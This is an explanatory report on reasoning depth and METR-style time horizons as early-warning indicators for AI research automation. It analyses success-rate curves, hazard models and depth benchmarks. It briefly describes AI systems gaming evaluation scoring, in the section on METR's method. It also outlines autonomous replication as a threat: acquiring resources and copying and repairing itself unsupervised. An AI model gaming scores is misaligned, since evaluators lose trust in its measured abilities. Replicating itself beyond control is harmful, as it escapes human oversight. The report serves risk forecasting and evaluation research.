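# Reliable reasoning depth as a leading indicator in AI timeline and risk forecasts

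## What is being forecast, and what reasoning depth means

Reasoning depth is the number of inference steps, each depending on earlier ones, that a task requires or that a system completes correctly. People who forecast AI progress care about it because the events they most want to predict, such as AI systems doing AI research without human help, involve long chains of work in which an early mistake spoils the later steps. If the chains that systems can complete grow longer well before those events, depth could serve as a warning sign, though forecasters disagree about how good a sign it would be.

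### The outcomes

Most of the current argument is about research automation, meaning AI systems taking over AI research. Some of this has already happened. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents (AI systems that use tools and act over many steps) finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI was measuring its own agents, and the results vary a lot by kind of work. Agents succeeded alone 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

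A second measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. They concluded in November that AI development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure. Forecasters use the term "uplift" for how much AI assistance speeds up a given kind of work.

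The disputed milestone comes later, when AI systems do all of AI research and development and each generation builds the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects the resulting "intelligence explosion" in 2027. The November 2026 essay *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the probability of full automation in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Its author would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to full automation existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had tried to slow things down.

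Autonomous replication is a system's ability to obtain resources, copy itself and keep running without human help. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, name it as a danger alongside the autonomous development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A system trying to replicate would have to obtain money or computing power, install a working copy of itself, and repair that copy when something broke. Each step depends on the one before, as in other long unsupervised work such as an extended break-in to a computer network. A person chatting with an AI model often catches its mistakes partway through, but nobody is there to do so in unsupervised work.

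Many developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities, so a measurement that changes early has a practical use. A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the outcome being forecast and helps to predict it. Building permits are the textbook case, since builders apply for them months before the houses go up. Reasoning depth would qualify if the chains of reasoning that models can complete reliably grew longer before research was automated, and if knowing their length improved forecasts. The second condition is harder to establish, because many things that rose before 2026 don't help to predict what happens in 2028.

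### One puzzle, three steps and then ten

Suppose Ana works on the fourth floor of a building. Ben works two floors above Ana, Chen's floor number is half of Ben's, and Dora works five floors above Chen. So Ben is on 6, Chen on 3 and Dora on 8. This puzzle has a depth of three because Dora's floor depends on Chen's, which depends on Ben's, so the three must be worked out in order.

The puzzle can be extended with seven more people. Emil (floor 7) works one floor below Dora, Fay (5) works two below Emil, Gus (10) works on twice Fay's floor number, Hana (6) works four below Gus, Ivo (3) works on half Hana's number, Jun (9) works six above Ivo, and Kim (7) works two below Jun. The depth is now ten, but no step is harder than those in the short version, and a ten-year-old could do any of them.

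The room for error has changed. Suppose the solver mistakenly puts Chen on floor 4. Dora then moves to 9, Emil to 8, Fay to 6 and Gus to 12. An attentive solver notices that the building has no twelfth floor and goes back to fix the mistake, but an inattentive one carries on and puts Kim on 8.

Step reliability is the probability that a system gets one step right, given that the earlier steps were right. If errors are independent, these probabilities multiply, so a solver that is nearly always right on a single step can still be unlikely to get through a hundred without a mistake. Catching errors matters just as much as avoiding them. Success on long tasks depends on how many steps a system can complete without an *uncorrected* error, and a system can increase that number by making fewer errors or by catching more of them.

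Depth is different from the length of an answer, though the two are easy to confuse. Language models usually write a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards its answer, and this can run to pages on a shallow problem. If the clues tied all ten people directly to Ana, with Ben two floors above her, Chen one below her, and so on, the written solution would be about as long as before. But the depth would be one, and a mistake about Ben would not affect the answer for Chen. METR's page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, applies the same principle to METR's tests. It does not count a thousand one-hour math problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could divide them up.

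Difficulty per step is a separate property. If one clue in the three-step puzzle depended on an unsolved problem in number theory, the puzzle would still have three steps, but nobody could finish it. A statement like "this system can reason to a depth of fifty" therefore means little without specifying the kind of step, because a system's reliability per step on easy arithmetic is weak evidence of its reliability per step on research mathematics.

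Breadth of knowledge is also different from reasoning depth. If a clue puts Ben on the floor whose number equals the number of moons of Mars, the solver has to know that Mars has two moons, and being good at chaining steps together won't supply that fact.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Dependent steps are easy to count in a puzzle but nearly impossible to count in a software project, where people would not even agree on what a step is. Forecasters mostly use a proxy called a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A system with a two-hour horizon may take much less than two hours to complete a two-hour task, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they get right.

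Kwa and colleagues start the measurement with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing stock trades run thirty times faster takes eight hours. All the tasks are verifiable, meaning a computer can check success quickly and automatically.

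Skilled people then do the tasks while being timed. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. The contractors start each task without prior context. When METR gave contractors some repairs from its own codebase, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer, who would get much less done in that time than an experienced employee.

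Next the AI system makes six independent attempts at each task, with tools and a limit on how much text it may produce, and reviewers look for runs in which it gamed the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running from near-certain success to near-certain failure, to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from eight to sixteen. In its simplest form it is

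p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the fraction is exactly one half. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. A system with a one-hour horizon at 50% would then have a twelve-minute horizon at 80%, and about a 14% chance on an eight-hour task. So a headline figure of "one hour" hides a long slope on both sides, and someone who needs work done reliably should be looking at the twelve minutes.

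### The trend so far

In January, METR (2026) reported a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. METR updated the measurement on November 20, 2026, with new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that the newest systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

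That last figure is third-hand, but it fits the older ones. Going from one hour to a forty-hour week takes a little over five doublings, or about nineteen months at 3.6 months each. That is almost exactly the gap between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra. However, the measure changed during that time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

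The horizon estimates are less trustworthy than their growth rate. The January table rested on 228 tasks, of which only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In March METR (2026) reported fixing a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures run somewhat high. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was twelve hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The interval was wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit on its horizon. By May METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then had.

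The pseudonymous outside analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reached much the same conclusion in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who failed raised horizons by 28% to 47%. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at tasks of a minute or longer succeeded. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had taken on the harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time.

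### From a longer chain to a changed forecast

A time horizon only partly measures depth. An eight-hour task may take a person eight hours because it has many dependent steps, because one step is very hard, or because there is a lot to read. METR excludes work that people could trivially split up, and its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem, so dependence between steps is built in to some extent. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the summary published alongside the original paper, METR wrote that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than finding the skill or knowledge for a single step. Kwa and colleagues credit most of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better logical reasoning and tool use.

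If that is right, depth is the binding constraint, meaning that easing it would raise performance most and improving anything else would help little until then. But the puzzle shows that the constraint can easily be something else. If the note with Ana's floor were locked in a drawer, even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out Kim's floor. Skill with the clues also doesn't help anyone decide whether Kim's floor was worth finding out.

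One of METR's own results casts doubt on the simple picture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If every task in that range were a coin flip, six attempts at a task would all come out the same way only about 3% of the time, so the result depended on the particular task. The difference between tasks could still be depth, since two tasks that take a person two hours may contain very different numbers of dependent steps. It could equally be that the system lacked a piece of knowledge or didn't know how to use a tool.

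A forecaster who thinks reasoning depth is the main limit on AI progress should revise a forecast substantially when a system starts to reason reliably over longer chains, and should treat the doubling of horizons almost as a countdown. Others expect the gains to be limited first by judgment, or by the knowledge and access that a real workplace demands. Judgment here means choosing what to do, and telling whether the result is good when no quick check exists. METR's November tests found that systems were still behind people at this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from the same month, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is widening.

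## Converting step reliability into success on long tasks

Forecasters who use reasoning depth need to convert reliability on a single step into the probability of finishing a long task. The simplest conversion is one line of algebra, and most of the disagreement is about how far real tasks depart from it.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, given that the earlier steps were right, and p is the same throughout. The chance of getting through N steps without an error is then

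S(N) = p^N

At p = 0.99, the ten-step puzzle about the office building comes out right about 90% of the time, and a hundred steps of the same kind about 37% of the time. Setting p^N equal to one half and solving for N gives the length of chain that the system completes half the time:

N50 = ln 0.5 / ln p

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and a single error fails the task, a system has a 50% chance of completing a task of N50 = ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. N50 is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. When errors are rare, N50 is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a system that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would move the score from 99% to 99.9%, which most people would read as noise.

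Error correction enters the formula in the same way. A system that makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and corrects 90% of those errors has an uncorrected error rate of 0.1%, so it again has a 50% chance of completing a chain of about 693 steps. Success rates alone don't distinguish fewer errors from better correction.

The algebra assumes that every step is equally reliable and that errors are independent, but neither is quite true of real work. A system that has misunderstood the assignment will get many steps wrong together, and one that can't handle a particular file format may fail at the same step on every attempt.

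### The half-life model

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, worked with skilled human time instead of steps. If a task contains one risky step for every s minutes of human work, a task of t minutes contains t/s of them, and the formula becomes

S(t) = p^(t/s) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% time horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same curve. The hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, stays constant, and T50 is the system's half-life.

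A system with a half-life of twelve hours has about a 5.6% chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. Its chance of completing a twelve-hour task is 50% whether the task is divided into 144 five-minute steps at about 99.5% reliability or 720 one-minute steps at about 99.9%. So a figure for step reliability means little without the step's length.

Ord used the model to explain why a system that can do one day's work can't do two days' work just by continuing for a second day. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has a 25% chance of getting both right. Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

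The horizon at any other required success rate r follows directly:

T_r = T50 × ln r / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon 1/693. Ord's paper gives 1/70 for both 99% and 99.9%. The 99.9% figure is a mistake because, according to the paper's next line, each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. A forecaster who copied that figure would overstate the 99.9% horizon tenfold.

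Ord's evidence was suggestive at best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The model predicts 0.32, and Ord attributed the difference to noise. Exponential curves, which have one adjustable parameter instead of two, fitted METR's results better than METR's own curves for some systems and worse for others. Ord ran no formal test but called for one. The model did explain why METR had found nearly identical doubling times for 50% and 80% horizons (212 and 213 days). If the hazard rate halves every seven months, the horizon at every success rate doubles every seven months.

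A constant hazard fit people's results less well. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put them at about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord thought people might be better than AI agents at repairing their earlier mistakes. However, the chart pools people of different ability, and pooling alone can produce the same pattern.

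Suppose half the people in a group have a half-life of one hour, the other half have a half-life of eight hours, and each person's hazard rate is constant. The group's success rate falls to 50% on tasks of about 2.4 hours. If everyone had the same constant hazard rate, the success rate would be 6% on tasks four times as long, at 9.6 hours. The actual rate is about 22%, because almost everyone who succeeds on tasks of that length belongs to the stronger half.

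### Why Ord gave up the constant hazard

Hamilton (2026) ran something close to the test Ord had asked for. The idea came from an old puzzle about cancer. A blue whale has a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but it doesn't get a thousand times as many cancers, probably because large animals evolved better error correction. Hamilton wanted to know whether AI agents become more robust in a similar way, and refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool in the statistics of survival:

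S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

With k = 1 this is Ord's model. The hazard rises over time if k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1, as it does for newborns, who are much safer after the first weeks.

Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model and for people. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% with each doubling of elapsed time, and at 0.37 by about 35%. Stronger models had a lower hazard throughout a task, but their k was no closer to the human value, so recent progress seems to have lowered the whole hazard curve without changing its shape. Hamilton warned against relying too heavily on this result because the fits estimate two correlated parameters from limited data.

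Less than two weeks later, Ord abandoned the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because k was statistically significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. One result remained puzzling. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, and Ord had expected its k to be close to the human value. Instead, its k was similar to those of the other AI models.

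The agreement across all the models is weaker evidence than it looks because they took the same tests, so anything about the tests that pushes k down will push it down for every model. METR's success rates also don't show when in a task an agent went wrong. They record only whether each attempt passed, so the claim that the hazard falls as a task goes on is an inference from comparing short tasks with long ones.

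Ord had already noted, in a footnote to the first paper, that tasks can differ in hazard just as people do. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average hazard across them will fall over time even when the hazard within each task is constant. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on tasks of about two hours suggest that tasks differ substantially in this way.

Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimated in March that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. If a task that METR lists at two minutes really takes ten, failures on it make the system look unreliable on two-minute tasks.

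A falling hazard could also mean that long tasks contain fewer risky steps per hour. If the number of risky steps grows as t^0.6, a system with constant step reliability will follow a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Doubling task length would then increase the number of risky steps by about 52% instead of 100%. Studies that follow agents step by step can help separate these explanations, which matters for deciding whether depth is the main bottleneck.

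On this last reading, the horizon grows proportionally faster than the error rate falls. With k = 0.6, halving the error rate per step multiplies the 50% horizon by about 3.2, so doubling the horizon takes only about a third fewer errors. Someone who treats each doubling as a halving of the error rate would overestimate how fast systems are becoming reliable.

### Three curves for a twelve-hour system

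METR's own curve, the log-logistic, is a third candidate. Solved for the horizon at success rate r, it is

T_r = T50 × ((1 − r)/r)^(1/b)

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length on METR's tasks. The odds of failure therefore multiply by about 1.8 each time the task gets twice as long, which corresponds to b = 0.87.

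METR estimated a 50% horizon of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6. For a system with that horizon, the three curves agree only at twelve hours, where they are constructed to match.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% horizon | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
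| 99.9% horizon | 62 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% | 23% |

For one entry, ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 is 0.0145. Raising that to the power 1/0.6 gives 0.00086, and multiplying by twelve hours gives 37 seconds.

The task lengths at which the curves reach 80% success differ by a factor of about two, and at 99% success they differ by a factor of 17. Beyond twelve hours the order reverses, and the constant hazard gives the lowest success rate of the three. A forecaster who moves from Ord's first model to the Weibull should therefore expect more success on very long tasks and less on short ones.

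The value of k matters as much as the choice of curve. At k = 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range for leading models, the Weibull's 99% horizon is 6.5 minutes, longer than the log-logistic's. Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the log-logistic's, rather than about a sixth, because Ord's fitted values differ from those used here.

Real fits can be less favourable than the table. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 is flatter than average, with an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and extending it gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. A few failures on very easy tasks cause much of the flattening. METR explained in March that a steep curve predicts near-certain success on short tasks, so even a 90% success rate where the curve predicted 99.9% makes the fit shallow. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled,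 to over two hours. Its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the changed record was strictly better.

The data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven AI models and the log-logistic for another seven, with the log-logistic slightly better overall. METR tested the curves by hiding one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. Most of the curves did about equally well, and a log-logistic with the same slope for every AI model predicted best. Most of the apparent differences in slope between models seem to be noise, which is a good reason to use one ratio between 80% and 50% horizons for all of them.

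The candidate curves diverge only in the tails, where there is almost no data to test them against. On a 3.6-minute task, the log-logistic in the table predicts 99% success and the Weibull predicts 97%. Telling those apart with conventional confidence would take over 300 independent tasks of about that length, but METR's whole suite had about 230, ranging from one second to thirty hours. Hamilton estimated that it would take more than 10,000 tasks at the much lower failure rates that matter for critical systems. Ord and Hamilton both lean towards the Weibull because they find it a more plausible account of how agents fail, which is a reasonable prior rather than an empirical result.

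A system may have no 99.9% horizon, because its success rate may never get that high, even on very short tasks. One of METR's alternatives caps success at 99.5% however short the task, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. With that cap, the log-logistic 99% horizon in the example drops from 3.6 minutes to 1.6.

All of these figures scale with T50, which is itself uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that she did not take the twelve-hour estimate literally. METR found that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the estimate to just over seven hours, almost entirely because the model did so well on a handful of open-ended machine-learning problems among them. Correcting for noise in the human times, a very uncertain adjustment, lowered the twelve-hour estimate by 36%, to 7.6 hours.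 The estimate from the curve with one slope for every AI model started lower and fell by only 6%, to 7.9 hours, so the correction brought the two close together.

When a benchmark has few tasks of some lengths, a model's fitted horizon can also differ from its observed success rates. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its official 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model had solved no tasks lasting two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve. METR's original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where most of 2025's progress occurred.

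### Which success rate to use

METR reports the 50% horizon mainly because it is the easiest to estimate. Whether it suits a forecast depends on the consequences of failure. If someone can easily check the result and run the system again, 50% may be enough, since three independent attempts with a 50% chance each give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. But attempts are not independent. GPT-5 failed a third of tasks on all six attempts, and a seventh would probably not have helped.

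The 99% horizon is closer to what matters for a system that must work unchecked for weeks, but nobody has measured it. In a January note on the limits of its metric, METR (2026) estimated that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. The tasks would also need to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

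Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis posted in 2026, allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty and estimates two versions of the horizon. The first is the length at which a system has an 80% chance of solving a task of typical difficulty, and the second is the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a randomly chosen task. The second is shorter by roughly a factor of ten, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two estimates were about 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published 15 minutes.

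The reanalyst concluded that METR's numbers were too high by an order of magnitude, because a forecaster wants the answer for a random task. METR researchers replied that their curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, because the fit includes every attempt at every task of a given length. The reanalyst then withdrew the claim that METR had measured the typical task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suspected that the reanalyst had mistaken errors in estimated human completion times for real differences in difficulty.

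That seems likely to explain much of the gap, given how poor the guesses are. Even so, one recent model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, has an 80% horizon of 5 minutes in the reanalysis, 42 minutes on METR's curve, and perhaps more than an hour on the statistician's. For a forecast of work that needs 80% reliability, a range of several-fold in each direction reflects this uncertainty better than METR's point estimate. As long as the shape of the curve stays fixed, though, requiring a higher success rate lowers the trend without changing its doubling time, so it delays forecast dates by a fixed amount.

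### Comparing AI systems with people

A fixed success rate may be the wrong standard for very long tasks, because people don't meet it either. The alternative is to find the task length beyond which people succeed more often than the AI system. People have the lower k, so their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and they eventually overtake an AI system that starts out ahead.

Hamilton's values give a rough estimate of where the human and AI success curves cross. If people reach 50% at an hour and a half with k = 0.37, their success at twelve hours is about 22%, in line with what Ord read off METR's chart. An AI system with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours and k = 0.6, roughly GPT-5's position, would do better than those people on tasks up to about 4.6 hours and worse on longer ones. Using this crossover point as the measure of capability gives a figure twice as high as the system's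 50% horizon.

For a system with a twelve-hour horizon, the same calculation puts the crossing point at about 340 hours, or more than eight working weeks. That number means almost nothing, because both curves are below 1% by then and the longest task in METR's suite was under thirty hours. The crossing point is also extremely sensitive to which people are used for comparison. If better-motivated or better-informed people had a 50% horizon of 16 hours, with the same k, the crossing would come at about 7.6 hours.

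METR had reason to distrust its human success rates, because many of the failures had causes that wouldn't apply to an AI system. Comparing AI systems with people is probably the right way to judge when a company would rather give work to AI systems, but it requires better human data than anyone has published. Until such data exists, a finding that AI systems outperform METR's contractors at every task length shouldn't be taken to mean that they outperform a company's own engineers.

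### Whether length predicts failure at all

All three curves assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI systems. METR checked this in July 2025 by applying its method to nine existing benchmarks. It considered a time horizon meaningless if the odds of failure rose by a factor of less than 1.28 with each doubling of task length, which corresponds to a slope below 0.25.

Competitive programming passed easily, with a slope well above 0.6, but questions about videos failed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, which extrapolates to a 50% horizon of more than a thousand minutes of video. METR wondered whether long stretches of irrelevant footage were hiding the effect, so it ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with the relevant segments marked, but length still made little or no difference.

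METR's explanation uses p^N. A question about an hour-long film may depend on two or three moments, just as a question about a short clip does, so N doesn't grow with t. In software, a longer task usually requires getting more things right.

A job's price predicted success no better than a video's length did. On a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to what the job paid, although pay should track hours at least loosely. METR found this surprising and could not explain it. The link between human time and AI failure can also weaken as systems improve. On a set of very hard science questions, human time predicted failure for the older GPT-4 Turbo but hardly at all for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

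For AI research, the work that matters most to these forecasts, task length does seem to predict failure. OpenAI's October success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks imply a slope of about 0.46 per doubling of task length, and its March rates imply 0.69. METR's average of 0.6 lies between the two, which is decent agreement given the different tasks and methods.

The kind of work affects success much more than one doubling of task length does. The odds of success were about eleven times higher for monitoring training runs than for writing the code that serves models to users. At METR's average slope, a task would have to become about sixteen times longer to lower the odds that much. Length may explain some of the gap if monitoring jobs tend to be short, but probably not most of it. For a forecaster, the kind of research task is therefore more useful to know than its length.

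## Testing whether reasoning depth gives early warning

A warning sign for research automation has to meet four conditions. It has to change before automation increases, early enough for someone to act. Its link to automation has to stay stable, so that a doubling next year implies roughly what a doubling implied last year. Forecasters have to be able to measure it repeatedly on one scale. And the link has to hold after training, because AI companies train their systems on whatever people measure, and a score raised on purpose may not imply the same thing about automation.

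Nobody can run these tests properly yet because full automation hasn't happened. Until it does, forecasters have to use nearer events, such as the faster pace of AI development that METR found at Anthropic. They also need a measure that isolates depth better than a time horizon does, since a time horizon can also rise when a system gains knowledge or learns to use a tool.

### Depth with everything else held fixed

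Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built such a measure in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, a paper for a workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. A program generates puzzles that take between 5 and 50 steps, in increments of five, with the same rules and kinds of step at every length. Five language models each attempted 40 puzzles at every length in each of three puzzle families, for 6,000 attempts in all.

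In the grid puzzles, the model tracks nine numbers in a three-by-three square through rotations, swaps of the corners and shifts of a row. In the variable puzzles, it tracks seven letters that each hold a different digit. In the alliance puzzles, ten agents form one new alliance or rivalry per step, and each new tie can imply others, since allies of allies become allies. The model writes down the whole state after every step, and a program finds the first wrong line.

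Chapra and colleagues then fitted p^N, which assumes a constant chance of success at each step. The results below are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the five models overall.

| Puzzle family | Reliability per step | Depth at 50% success | Success at 5 steps | Success at 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 98.7% | 53 steps | 98% | 55% |
| Grid | 92.9% | 9.4 steps | 58% | 10% |
| Alliances | 86.3% | 4.7 steps | 35% | 5% |

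The same model's depth varies elevenfold with the kind of puzzle. The ranking of models also depends on the puzzle. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better than Claude on the grid puzzle but much worse on the variables puzzle. On the alliances puzzle, the five models together failed 1,953 of 2,000 attempts.

The 4.7-step figure is shaky because the shortest puzzle had five steps, and Claude's success rate on it was 35%, compared with the 48% the fitted curve predicts. Taken alone, the 35% implies a reliability of 81% per step and a 50% depth of 3.3 steps.

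The formula is also inaccurate at high depths. On the grid it predicts 2.5% success at fifty steps, but Claude succeeded 10% of the time, and its success rate hardly fell between twenty and fifty steps. With only 40 attempts per depth this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the falling hazard that Hamilton found in METR's data. Chapra and colleagues call the formula optimistic, arguing that an error corrupts every step after it. That seems wrong, because the formula already counts a chain as failed at its first error, so later errors can't lower the predicted success rate any further.

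The line-by-line check found that 14.5% of correct answers across the benchmark followed a mistake in the written reasoning. For Claude on the alliance puzzles, the figure was 56%, though that is only about 14 answers out of 25. A forecaster who scores only final answers will overstate reasoning depth, especially on the hardest puzzles.

Changes to the prompt mostly didn't help. Claude solved none of twenty fifteen-step alliance puzzles, whether or not it was told to restate every relationship after each step. But giving each agent a labelled slot raised Claude's score to 20%, so part of the apparent ceiling came from the puzzle's layout.

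The main gap is that all five models were old by 2026, and none had the specialised reasoning training that most leading systems now get. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) tested two models that did, OpenAI's o4-mini and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, on 301 questions about patients' health records. Both were generally less accurate on questions that took more steps. DeepSeek-R1 answered 29% of one-step questions correctly, 35% of two-step, 21% of three-step and 12% of four-step. But a model that fails 71% of one-step questions has problems other than depth. The testers had also cut the records it was given to 4,000 characters, and questions with more steps probably need more of the record.

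It is also unclear how depth on puzzles relates to useful work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's software tasks, yet it usually lost track of five alliances. In METR's tests it could write and run programs, and a short program would track the alliances perfectly. A low score on a puzzle without tools is therefore weak evidence about what an agent can do with them. Chapra and colleagues found that the average step of the first error predicts accuracy better than a model's size does, but they measured both the step and the accuracy on the same attempts, so the finding doesn't settle how depth relates to useful work.

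### Depth without written reasoning

Models can also do some reasoning before they write anything. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how much. For the paper, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and elsewhere tested 14 models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to its GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-relevant questions. The models had to answer with no chain of thought ("no-CoT"), meaning without writing any reasoning first.

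The researchers measured a question's difficulty by the time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks came with such times. The researchers ran small trials for others and used estimates by a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, for the rest. Their second, independent measure was the fewest tokens (word fragments) of reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini used to reach a correct answer in any of eight attempts. They then fitted METR's logistic curve to both measures.

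GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes of human work, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. Since 2019, the time horizon has doubled every 373 days (95% interval 167 to 691) and the token horizon every 437 days (341 to 571). The doubling time stayed roughly the same when the researchers dropped any single model or kept only questions with measured human times.

Ward and colleagues give a horizon doubling time of 182 days for agents that write out their reasoning on METR's software tasks. At that rate the horizon quadruples in a year, while the horizon without written reasoning roughly doubles. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, which they attribute to written reasoning, the source of most of the gains since then.

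The statistical evidence for a gap is weaker than it looks from the two headline numbers. The interval for the unwritten trend includes 182 days, METR's original estimate for its own trend was 212 days, and the two sets of tasks are very different. The token measure is clearer evidence of a slower pace because its interval starts at 341 days, but that interval ignores any error in the token counts. Still, the difference in horizon length is hard to explain without written reasoning. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours, roughly 240 times GPT-5.5's three minutes without written reasoning, and differences between the tests are unlikely to account for that much.

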